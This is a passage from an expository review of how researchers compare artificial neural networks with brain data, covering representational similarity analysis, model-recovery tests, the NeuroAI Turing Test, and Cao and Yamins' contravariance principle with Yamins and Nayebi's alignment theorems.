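Now triple the weights going into the shape unit, along with its constant, and divide its outgoing weights by three. The unit's activity triples, but its effect on the next layer is exactly what it was before. Replacing the unit with nine copies, each with a ninth of the outgoing weight, has the same effect on the distances and also leaves the output unchanged. In another copy of the network, do the same to the texture unit instead. For the four crossed pictures, the squared Euclidean distances are:

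| The two images differ in | Original network | Shape unit amplified | Texture unit amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture only (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Shape only (2 pairs) | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Both (2 pairs) | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The RDMs of the two amplified networks have a correlation of −0.32, although the networks give the same output for every possible input.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this problem for networks with one hidden layer. It proves that, for a broad class of weight changes that leave a network's function intact, every change affects the hidden activity by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. An added feature can be a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the output but still contributes to the RDM.

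The possible range of RSA scores widens as a network gets more hidden units, until it reaches limits that don't depend on what the network computes. For ReLU networks whose inputs have many dimensions, as images do, those limits are typically −1 and 1. The number of extra units that suffices for P images is

P(P − 1)/2 − 1

For 92 images, this is 4,185. With that many spare units, someone could give a network almost any RSA score with human IT, from nearly perfect agreement to nearly perfect disagreement, without changing a single output. (Theiss and colleagues correlate tables of similarities, not distances.)

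This result shows only what is possible, since ordinary training doesn't deliberately add thousands of useless units, but trained networks do show a milder form of the problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an RSA comparison of many small networks trained to report particular features of their inputs. Networks trained on the same features should have had the most similar RDMs, but the scores didn't reliably reflect this, because some features accounted for much more of the variation in activity than others. In a simulation by Qian and colleagues, two systems shared a lot of variation that had nothing to do with the task. As the task-relevant variation became more similar, RSA scores soon stopped rising, but the correlation between the systems' decisions continued to reflect the change.

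Theiss and colleagues also identify a condition that removes much of the freedom. Under certain mathematical assumptions, all networks that compute the same function with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same geometry, and each feature counts according to its contribution to the output. This condition rules out tripling one set of weights and dividing another by three. Many training methods penalize large weights and so push networks toward this minimum, but may not reach it. Brains may be under a similar pressure to be efficient, though nobody has shown that it is strong enough to determine their geometry.

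In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue more optimistically that the choice of comparison matters little if the task is hard enough. But their theorems concern networks with few or no redundant units, so whether the theorems apply to the brain depends partly on how much of its activity is redundant.

How much the low scores matter depends on what we want to know. Nine copies of a shape unit carry out the same computation as one, so the difference in RDMs is misleading for someone interested in the algorithm. But networks can also compute the same function from different features, in which case a low score is correct, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

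### Do the measures agree?

A linear mapping would give the two amplified networks a perfect score with each other, since the fitted weights can undo the scaling. But linear mapping is still not a reliable test of function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers and are simple enough to analyze exactly. It found that how well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on whether their representations were specific to a task, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

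RSA, CKA and linear regression differ in what they count as a match, so they could favor different models of the brain. Soni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* and found that the choice of measure affected both the ranking of the models and which layer best matched each brain area.

Two fairly closely related measures can still rank models differently. Suppose their scores have a correlation of 0.7 across models and are roughly normally distributed. The measures will then rank a randomly chosen pair of models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. Both will usually rank a very good model above a very bad one, but a claim that one of two good models is more brain-like needs support from more than one measure.

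Some broader findings do hold when the measure changes. When Qian and colleagues repeated their analysis using RSA on whole categories, they again found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy resembled the monkeys less.

### Does RSA leave the mechanism open?

Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that these disagreements undermine the use of RSA as evidence about mechanisms. She accepts Kaplan and Craver's requirement that a model's parts map onto the parts of the brain responsible for the behavior. But a researcher who uses correlation distance assumes that the overall strength of a response doesn't help the brain distinguish objects, while one who uses Euclidean distance assumes that it does. She concludes that the two distances identify different mechanisms, and that RSA can't establish that a network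 has the brain's mechanism unless someone shows which one is relevant to object recognition.

Her main example is an fMRI study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. People saw faces turned to five angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron prefers a single view, and another was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views, such as 45 degrees to the left and to the right. Correlation distance favored the single-view hypothesis, but the two hypotheses did equally well with Euclidean distance.

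The example shows that the choice of distance can change what a researcher concludes, but the two measures didn't support rival mechanisms, because only one produced a conclusive result. The example would be stronger if Euclidean distance had favored the mirror-image hypothesis.

Grujičić is right that an RSA score alone can't identify the actual mechanism, and the shape and texture example supports this even when everyone agrees on the distance measure. She also makes the bolder claim that current networks don't even describe a possible mechanism for object recognition. She thinks a useful model of a possible mechanism has to identify something that makes a difference. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighborhoods divide by race merely because people prefer not to be in the minority. Networks, by contrast, have few constraints based on theories about the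 brain and don't specify whether the overall strength of a response matters.

This seems too strong. Researchers can change a network's training or architecture and observe the effects, as Saddler and colleagues did when they altered the simulated ear and the training sounds. This identifies factors that affect the results, even if it doesn't settle how the brain codes them.

Grujičić also proposes choosing between distance measures by testing whether networks with similar geometries under a given measure also make similar errors on unusual images, such as silhouettes. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) reports something close to this test, with 19 vision models, 9 similarity measures and 20 sets of behavioral data. Measures that compare the overall shape of the representations, including CKA, corresponded well to behavior,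 while linear predictivity, which neuroscientists use a lot, corresponded only moderately.

So there is now some basis for choosing between measures, although the test compares networks with one another and doesn't directly show which measure is best for comparing a network with a brain. A high score for two networks that behave very differently is a reason to distrust the measure, unless the networks use the same representation differently at a later stage. But if a measure gives a low score to two networks that behave alike, it may have detected a real difference in how they work. Judging measures by a simple correlation with behavior penalizes both results, so it could favor measures that miss differences that behavioral tests can't reveal. Grujičić regards the test as only a start and says that the best evidence would come from altering the neural activity and seeing whether recognition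 changes.

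## Would these comparisons recognize the right model?

Researchers can test a method of comparing models with brains by applying it to data from a known source. They pick one of the candidate models, generate data from it, and run the usual analysis as if the data came from an animal or a person. If the method works, it should rank that model as the best match. This check, called model recovery, tests the analysis rather than any theory about the brain. Repeating it with every candidate gives a rate of correct identification. If that rate is low, the method's ranking of models against a real brain doesn't deserve much trust.

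### Known networks in the brain's place

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, began by scoring networks of very different designs on Brain-Score's recordings. Within V2, V4 and IT, the scores varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, though in V1, networks built to imitate that area did clearly better. Either these designs are about equally good models of the visual system, or the scores can't distinguish them.

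To find out, the researchers used artificial networks in place of the brain. Six designs took turns as the "brain", including convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into earlier processing. The candidates always included a network of the same design, which in nearly every case had trained on the same images from a different random starting point. The conditions were more favorable than in experiments on real neurons, because there was no noise and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer, while those experiments usually record a few hundred neurons.

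With a linear mapping, the correct design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers of three of the networks. The most troubling mistake involved ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. Some of its layers were best matched by CORnet-S, which is recurrent, so a neuroscientist studying ResNet18 this way would have wrongly concluded that it was recurrent too. Researchers have argued for recurrence in the real ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predict it better.

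CKA, the relative of RSA, ranked the correct design first every time, though some wrong ones came close. Neither CKA nor the linear mapping reliably identified the target's broader type, convolutional network or transformer. To test this, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with each target, leaving out the target's exact design. This is closer to a real study, since nobody expects a candidate to match the brain in every detail. When the target was ResNet34, a convolutional network, the two groups' scores didn't differ significantly for six of its layers with the linear mapping and seven with CKA.

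The comparisons distinguished the designs better with photographs and rendered objects than with textures and noise, even in early layers. Brain-Score, however, uses textures and noise to test models of V1 and V2. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain some of the difference.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that AlexNet predicted the monkeys' brains about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, so higher prediction scores may not help much in finding a better model. Han and colleagues recommend testing a model's architecture separately, with anatomical experiments, and designing images to test particular hypotheses. For example, testing whether distant parts of an image affect each other's processing could show whether connections are local or dense.

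In the conference study *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that a comparison can also depend on the size of the random weights a network has before training. A network with small starting weights has to build hidden features that suit its task, while one with large starting weights, especially if it is wide, can solve the task mainly by learning to read out the random features it already has. As a result, networks that had learned the same task equally well could look similar or different under RSA, depending on their starting weights. Wide networks trained on different tasks could also look alike, because training had barely changed their hidden features.

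These results come from mathematical analysis of linear networks and simulations of small nonlinear ones. In some of the simulations, networks that had learned the training examples equally well differed on new examples, so some internal differences were relevant to behavior. Grant and colleagues conclude that the right comparison depends on the scientific question. Looking for a matching circuit requires a different measure than predicting responses to new stimuli.

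### Twenty models and 4.5 million judgments

Noise in real data makes recovery harder. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, included realistic noise and used human behavior instead of neural recordings. Their data came from an online experiment in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. They used 20 vision networks and about 4.5 million of these judgments, covering 1,854 objects.

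A network needs some extra machinery to do this task:

1. Record the activity of its final layer for each image, and multiply it by a matrix of fitted weights that can strengthen, weaken or mix the network's features.
2. Calculate the similarity S of each pair of images, which is the dot product of their transformed patterns.
3. Convert the similarities into choices. The more alike images b and c are, the more likely the network is to pick a as the odd one out:

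P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

The constant T controls how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity between a cat and a dog is 2, and the similarity of either one to a car is 0. The network picks the car 79 percent of the time with T = 1, but only 58 percent with T = 2. People shown the same three images agree only about two-thirds of the time, so Avitan and Golan adjusted T until each network's simulated answers were as variable as people's.

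They first fitted all the networks to the human judgments. Several predicted people's choices nearly as well as the noise allowed, and none was significantly better than all the others.

For the recovery test, Avitan and Golan used one of the fitted networks to generate synthetic answers to a new set of trials. They then reset all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, to their original features and fitted new weights to the synthetic data. The winner was the network that best predicted answers about images left out of the fitting. They ran 600 of these simulated experiments at each of 18 sample sizes.

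Guessing would identify the right network 5 percent of the time. With a few thousand judgments, the comparisons identified it in less than 20 percent of the experiments. With 100,000 judgments, a more typical study size, they identified it in less than half, and with 4.2 million, in less than 80 percent.

Adding ten more networks to the candidates lowered the best rate to about 70 percent. The rate was not much higher on easier questions. The analysis identified the right type of training (with labels, without labels, or with captions) 73.7 percent of the time. It chose correctly between just two architectures, convolutional network and transformer, 70.3 percent of the time.

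### Why the wrong model wins

The number of fitted weights doesn't seem to explain the poor recovery. A network with more features gets a larger weight matrix, but recovery was no better when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, which gave them all the same number of weights.

The mistakes were systematic. A version of CLIP ResNet-50, which OpenAI trained to match images with text, often ranked first when another network had produced the data. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second place, on average, on data they had produced themselves.

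Avitan and Golan found two main causes. One is how much the fitting changes a network's similarities. If a network's original similarities are quite unlike people's, the fitted weights have to rearrange them a lot, and the resulting answers resemble human answers more than they resemble the network's original features. A competing network that started closer to people can predict those answers more easily than the network that produced them, which has to learn the rearrangement again.

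The other factor is effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions that carry a meaningful share of the variation in a network's activity. Networks with higher effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover. Both findings come from a regression across pairs of networks, so they are only associations, though the first has a plausible explanation.

CLIP ResNet-50 often beats the true network, so coming first in a real experiment would be weaker evidence for it than for a network that rarely beats the true one.

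Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility in weighting the networks' features: the original features with no fitting, one weight per feature, a matrix that reduces the features to ten mixtures, and a full matrix. As flexibility increased, the networks predicted human judgments better, but the analysis became worse at identifying which network had produced the synthetic data. A researcher who chooses the analysis with the best predictions is therefore likely to have the most trouble telling the models apart.

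Banning fitting altogether isn't a good solution, though, because a comparison without fitting would penalize a network that had learned the same features as people but in different proportions.

The exact percentages depend on these 20 networks and this one behavioral task. The problem could be milder or more severe with neural recordings, which contain many continuous measurements for each image. The simulations also had an important advantage over real research, because the true model was always among the candidates. In a real experiment, the true model is the human visual system, which is not among the candidates, so researchers can at best hope that the winner resembles it in the ways that matter.

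Choosing images on which the models disagree, as Avitan and Golan suggest, should help. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) supports this. In its simulations, sets of faces chosen to make the models disagree identified the right model more often than randomly chosen faces did, for all three families of stimuli.

### Very different networks, equal scores

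Poor identification could explain a common finding in studies of IT, that very different networks predict it about equally well after fitting. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 images. The networks ranged from 8 to 201 layers and from 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The researchers used RSA but reweighted the features within each layer and then the layers. They tested the result on people and images they hadn't used for fitting.

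Trained networks explained 57 percent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by another 124 percent. After training and fitting, all nine networks did equally well. Storrs and colleagues think the networks' shared properties, such as a deep hierarchy of filters that each cover a small part of the image, matter more than their differences. They may be right, but fitting contributed more than training did, and Avitan and Golan's simulations suggest that fitting can hide real differences between models. Sixty-two images is also a small set for distinguishing nine good models.

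*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for 224 models. Many predicted brain activity similarly well even though their internal representations clearly differed. Conwell and colleagues suggest that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

Another possibility is that the networks share whatever makes them resemble the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked for dimensions that appear in many networks regardless of their architecture, task or training data. These shared dimensions also matched human fMRI responses best. Removing all but a network's ten or so most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

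If Chen and Bonner are right, the ties aren't just an artifact of flexible fitting, and a stricter mapping wouldn't necessarily break them. But the ties still wouldn't show which mechanism is right, because a score that depends mainly on a few dimensions common to most networks reflects little of what else the networks do.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A method can rank models correctly without establishing when one is good enough. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should differ from individual brains no more than those brains differ from one another. They want models to meet this standard in both behavior, as in Alan Turing's original test, and internal representations.

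Let Xᵢ be the responses of animal or person i to a set of stimuli, let Xₘ be the model's responses to the same stimuli, and let d be some measure of the difference between two sets of responses. There are two collections of distances to compare:

between individuals: d(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for every pair i ≠ j

between the model and individuals: d(Xₘ, Xᵢ) for every i

The model passes if the two collections do not differ significantly in a statistical test and the model's distances are not systematically larger on average. Both collections need correcting for noise. For correlations, this means dividing by the square root of the product of the two systems' reliabilities. If two animals' RDMs correlate at 0.4, and repeated measurements correlate at 0.8 for one animal and 0.5 for the other, the corrected correlation is 0.4/√(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63.

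By this standard, some models look much better than they do against an ordinary noise ceiling. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90 percent of the agreement between animals on standard recordings from monkey IT and mouse visual cortex. Networks fall far short in monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex, and RSA also shows a clear gap in human auditory cortex. Feather and colleagues think researchers should stop pursuing small improvements on the IT recordings and collect harder datasets.

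The formal test is statistically weak because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. With two monkeys and a linear mapping, there are two distances between animals (one in each direction) and two between the model and the animals. Four numbers can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, so a permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/6. At the usual threshold of 0.05, no model could fail this part of the test, however unlike a monkey it was. The result would then depend entirely on the comparison of averages. It would be safer to require evidence that the model falls within a stated margin. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that limited data can make their test too lenient, and they treat a pass as a reason to record more neurons and use more stimuli.

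They also let the researcher choose the measure d. They say this helps protect against researchers optimizing for a single benchmark, and they recommend using several measures. But a model can then pass with one measure and fail with another.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found this in *Only Brains Align with Brains* when they applied the idea to 47 vision networks, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. With a linear mapping, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost all visual areas. With RSA, they reached that level less readily, and for most areas several quite different networks effectively tied for first.

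A network can predict a person's brain responses better than another person's brain does, because a single person's recording contains noise and individual quirks. Feather and colleagues suggest that some models resemble an average brain more than any particular one. Höfling and colleagues also calculated how well the average of nine people predicts the tenth, which set a substantially higher target for models.

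They then added a stricter requirement. One person's V1 activity most closely resembles another person's V1 activity, and it resembles activity in other visual areas to varying degrees. This profile of scores is stable from person to person, so a good model of V1 should have the same profile. None of the networks matched these profiles as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA networks, which learn from unlabeled video and had the highest ordinary scores, matched the profiles poorly for most areas. A network that predicts V1 and much later areas equally well may be useful for predicting brain activity, but it's probably not a good model of V1.

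A stricter test could be too strict for anything to pass. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) checked for this by including cases that ought to pass. Control variables could account for language models' apparent match with the brain, but the same procedure gave positive results for real brain data and for a signal planted in synthetic data. This shows that the language models didn't fail simply because the test was impossible to pass.

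### Mapping one animal onto another

Cao and Yamins argued that the mapping between a model and a brain should be the kind that researchers need between two brains, but they couldn't say exactly what kind that was. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) tried to identify it in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. A set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of the other. Pairing each neuron with exactly one other neuron is stricter than allowing any linear mixture, because every such pairing is also a linear mapping.

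They began with simulated animals, which were copies of one network trained from different random starts. A linear mapping between two copies worked only moderately well in the middle layers. The reason turned out to be the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed input. Before that step, the copies' activity was almost linearly related. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the nonlinear function f, applied a linear mapping W, and put the function back:

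predicted response = f(W f⁻¹(x))

Here x is the activity of one copy, and f(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is a smooth approximation of setting negative values to zero. This mapping predicted the other copy's activity nearly as well as a flexible seven-layer network did, but was better at distinguishing one layer from another.

Thobani and colleagues measured that second ability, which they call specificity, with the formula

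s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same layer in different copies, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses from other layers. Some invented numbers show why the strictest mapping isn't always the most specific:

| Mapping | Same layer (a) | Other layers (b) | Specificity (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too strict | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| In between | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
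| Too flexible | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A mapping that is too strict makes even matching layers look different. This happened with soft matching, which pairs individual units as closely as possible when the two systems have different numbers of them. It had lower specificity than linear regression in the simulated animals, in recordings from 31 mice, and in fMRI data from people. An approximate version of the new mapping gave the best predictions between mice. In people, this version did no better than linear regression, possibly because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect of the nonlinear function.

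They also propose mapping in both directions. If a model contains everything in the brain plus many features the brain lacks, it may predict the brain perfectly, but the brain won't be able to predict the model. Thobani and colleagues tried this on networks trained with a spatial constraint that encourages a brain-like layout of units. Predicting the brain from these networks barely separated them from ordinary ones, but predicting the networks from the brain clearly favored those with a moderate constraint.

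Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting well and identifying the right mechanism. This need not contradict Avitan and Golan, because the two studies tested different things. Thobani and colleagues measured specificity, the ability to tell one layer or brain area from another, such as V1 from a later area. Avitan and Golan asked whether an analysis could tell 20 rival models apart after each had adjusted to the same judgments, which is much harder. The best mapping Thobani and colleagues found for the human data was also linear regression, which misidentified ResNet18 as a recurrent network in Han and colleagues' experiment. Mapping in both directions might prevent such mistakes, but Thobani and colleagues' simulations don't settle this because the simulated animals all had the same architecture.

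Predicting a model from a brain has its own problems. An experiment records only some of the brain's neurons, so the recordings may fail to predict a feature of the model simply because the relevant neurons weren't sampled. Noise in the recordings has a similar effect, and Thobani and colleagues could not correct for it in the fMRI data when predicting the model from the brain.

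## Do hard tasks force brains and networks to the same solution?

Comparisons of internal activity often can't identify the right model, so it would help if performance alone could rule out some models. Cao and Yamins argue that it can when the task is hard enough. According to their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. Almost any network can learn to tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background. Far fewer can sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so two networks that can are more likely to work in similar ways.

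The principle would explain why some networks resemble the visual system even though they never trained on neural data. Networks like AlexNet develop early units that prefer stripes at a particular angle, as many V1 neurons do, and their layers tend to match the visual areas in order. Cao and Yamins argue that a network trained only on labeled photographs would be very unlikely to predict the responses of neurons deep in the visual system if the two had nothing important in common. They point to similar convergence in evolution, where several lineages of animals developed fins separately.

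Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. A therefore has no more solutions than B, and they call the principle a tautology. But it doesn't follow that A's solutions are more alike. The numbers 1 and 100 make up a much smaller set than all the whole numbers from 1 to 100, yet they are as far apart as any two numbers in the larger set. Finding out whether the solutions to hard tasks resemble one another requires a separate proof or an experiment.

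Cao and Yamins also accept that some features of the brain may be accidents of evolution. If several solutions were possible and only one happened to evolve, a network trained on the same task could easily find another.

### Why a ReLU can reveal individual units

Yamins and Nayebi supply proofs for certain kinds of network. They distinguish two ways in which a layer of network A can match a layer of network B. Let z(x) be the list of inputs that the layer's units receive for image x, before the nonlinear step. The layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear mapping plus a constant) turns one list into the other without losing information:

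z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a, for every image x in the task

Here T is a matrix of weights and a is a list of constants. Each unit in B may be a mixture of all the units in A. Strong alignment requires each unit in A to have its own counterpart in B, with the same input apart from a change of scale. The privileged axes (the directions that correspond to single units) then match too.

A layer with two units shows how the nonlinear step connects these standards. Suppose B's inputs are A's inputs rotated by 45 degrees, and enlarged a little to keep the numbers whole. If A's units receive z₁ and z₂, B's units receive z₁ − z₂ and z₁ + z₂. A ReLU then turns negative values into zero:

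| Image | A before ReLU | B before ReLU | A after ReLU | B after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before the ReLU, the rotation loses no information, because A's values can be computed from B's. After the ReLU, B responds identically to images 3 and 4, but A's second unit still responds differently to them. If A's next layer gives that unit a nonzero weight, no choice of weights in B can reproduce the input to that layer.

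A ReLU unit's response bends where its input crosses zero. A's responses bend where z₁ = 0 or z₂ = 0, and B's bend where z₁ = z₂ or z₁ = −z₂. An affine map can stretch and rotate the activity, but it can't remove a bend. So if the networks are weakly aligned at both this layer and the next, their bends must be in the same places, and their units must match one to one.

This argument applies only to units that the network uses for the task. The unit's input must be positive for some images and negative for others, and the next layer must give the unit's output nonzero weight. A ReLU unit whose input is always positive is linear over those images, so a network can mix it with other such units and still do the task equally well.

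The theorem therefore ties the number of matched units to the difficulty of the task:

share of A's units with a match ≥ m(ε) / d

A's layer has d units, and m(ε) is the smallest number of used units with which a network of this general design can reduce its error to ε. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60, the theorem guarantees that at least 60 of A's units have partners in B, but if the task needs only 5, it guarantees only 5.

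Yamins and Nayebi don't measure m for any real task. They expect m/d to be moderate or high in practice, partly because larger networks keep performing better, which suggests that the networks use their extra capacity. This evidence is fairly indirect, and Yamins and Nayebi suggest more direct tests, such as removing units from a trained network or retraining a narrower one.

### From the last layer backward

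So far the argument has assumed that two neighboring layers are already weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under stronger conditions, agreement at the last layer is enough. They call the process zippering:

1. Suppose A and B match at the last layer, up to an affine map.
2. Each network computes that layer as a weighted sum of the nonlinear responses of the units one layer back.
3. If neither network has redundant units, there is generally only one way to write such a sum, apart from the order and scale of its terms. The units one layer back must therefore match.
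4. The same reasoning then applies to the layer before that, and so on toward the input.

There are exceptions, such as layers that cancel one another out. Yamins and Nayebi show that these exceptions require such special combinations of weights that randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one.

Real networks never agree perfectly, and a small mismatch at the last layer can correspond to a larger one further back. If the mismatch grows by a factor of at most L per layer, then k layers back

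share of matched units ≥ 1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. With the invented values e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 100 and L = 2, the guarantee is 96 percent one layer back, 84 percent two layers back and 36 percent three layers back. Four layers back, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing. Nobody has yet calculated L for a standard architecture, so it's unclear how far back the guarantee would reach in practice.

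Even so, this is the strongest case for inferring mechanism from performance. For networks that meet the conditions, matching final outputs on every input in the task would show that individual units also match at every level of the hierarchy.

### Do brains meet the conditions?

The networks must be minimal, with no redundant units in the layers compared. This assumption excludes anything like the unnecessary steps in Flanagan's computer. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favors minimal brains because such brains save energy, but they say this still needs testing.

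Learning must also avoid the exceptional combinations of weights. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could still reach them even if they have zero probability under random choice. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to think that learning favors these combinations, but they haven't ruled it out.

The theorem requires the last layers to nearly match, which is stricter than requiring equal accuracy. Two networks can both get 80 percent of ImageNet right and make different mistakes. Even identical labels wouldn't be enough, because the full activity of the last layer has to nearly match. In an ImageNet network, that could mean the scores for all 1,000 categories, not just which score is the highest one. It also isn't obvious which brain area should count as the last layer.

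The main proofs cover networks in which activity flows forward through ReLUs or a smooth equivalent. The two networks can differ in depth if their layers correspond. In transformers, unit-level matching applies to some components, but not to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results. Yamins and Nayebi think the ideas will probably extend to recurrent networks, but the main theorems don't cover the brain's recurrent connections or spikes.

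Trained networks seem to match the theory only in part. Thobani and colleagues found that copies of one network were almost linearly related before each nonlinear step but much less so after it. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the networks really use their nonlinear units. But units that matched one to one before the step would still match after it, so the copies' units can't have been fully aligned. Other studies have found unit-to-unit matches that are better than chance, which fits partial alignment.

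The brain and the model would also have to solve the same hard task to converge, but the visual system did not evolve to classify ImageNet images. Networks' predictions of IT do not keep improving as their ImageNet accuracy rises, so greater accuracy does not always make them more brain-like.

A laboratory test is much easier than the tasks in these arguments. Someone may have to choose between two objects or say which of two tones is higher. The contravariance principle implies that such an easy task has many different solutions, so passing it is weak evidence about the mechanism, as the test with transposed tones illustrated. Cao and Yamins recommend that neuroscientists study difficult, natural tasks for this reason. A modeler could reply that the network also learned a hard task in training. That may be a good reason to expect a brain-like mechanism, but then most of the support comes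 from the training task, and the laboratory test adds little.

### Agents that make the same bets

A more general theorem needs no assumptions about layers or ReLUs. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers agents that bet on whether an outcome will follow a series of actions, given everything they have observed so far. The agent's regret measures how far it falls short of the best possible bet:

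regret = 1 − (agent's chance of winning) / (best possible chance)

If the outcome has an 80 percent chance and the agent bets on it 90 percent of the time, it wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8, or 0.075.

Suppose that two histories leave the agent's memory in the same state, but one calls for a confident yes and the other for a confident no. The agent has to bet the same way after both, so it will do badly after at least one. An agent with low regret must therefore have different memory states after such histories.

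Nayebi concludes that two agents have equivalent memories if their regret on the same bets approaches zero, the bets are varied enough to expose every relevant difference between histories, and neither memory stores distinctions that the bets don't require. Each state of one memory then corresponds to exactly one state of the other.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that neither memory makes unnecessary distinctions. Low regret ensures that each memory makes all the distinctions the bets require, and minimality ensures that it makes no others, so both must make the same ones. The correspondence between the memories can still be arbitrarily complicated, like a code that replaces every word in a book with a random number. It shows that both agents tell the same situations apart, but not that they compute their bets in the same way.

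### Elephants in the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues make the opposite case in *Not all solutions are created equal*. They begin with linear networks, which multiply an input x by two matrices of weights, W₁ and then W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

so Q changes the hidden activity without affecting the output. The researchers used this freedom on a network that had learned where various items belong in a hierarchy. They chose weights for which the hidden activity, drawn as a plot, formed the shape of an elephant. The network still gave the right answers.

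This doesn't contradict Yamins and Nayebi, because a linear network has no bends that would reveal the rotation. But Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its label for any training image. Only the labels had to stay the same, not the full outputs, and the network may have had many more units than it needed. The example so shows how much the theorems depend on minimal networks and matching outputs.

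The digit network's representations reflected the task before the researchers altered them, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce an elephant. Braun and colleagues found that in linear networks, resistance to noise in the weights favors representations that reflect the task, while good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input do not. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 4 using two weights, which could be 1 and 4 or 2 and 2. Small random errors in the weights cause an average squared error in the output proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for the first pair and 8 for the second. In larger linear networks, minimizing this error determines how similar the hidden patterns for any two inputs are. The strength of the brain's synapses also fluctuates, so brains may be under similar pressure. However, recordings from several species show that the activity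 a stimulus evokes can drift over time, even though perception and behavior seem stable.

Networks also reach different solutions without being steered toward them. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports substantial variety in solutions to three tasks but much less on a fourth, in which the relevant signal depended on the context. The variety came from only a handful of mechanisms. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023), networks that solved the same task had more varied internal dynamics when their output weights were large. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes several internal structures that emerged from training on one task.

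These tasks are much simpler than recognizing objects, so Cao and Yamins could have predicted the variety. A study by Huang and colleagues, which Yamins and Nayebi cite, supports their view more directly. It found that harder tasks made the internal dynamics of recurrent networks more similar, even though the weights became less similar. Difficulty seems to promote convergence, but the results with output weights suggest that how much networks converge also depends on how they are set up.

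### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The contravariance principle concerns systems that solve the same task. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the bolder proposal that networks trained on different tasks, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, as pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world.

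Their main theoretical reason is a version of contravariance, that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few. They also prove convergence in an idealized world where both a picture and a sentence capture everything about an event. A network that learns to distinguish events that occur close together from random pairs will, under certain conditions, represent events a and b with a similarity of

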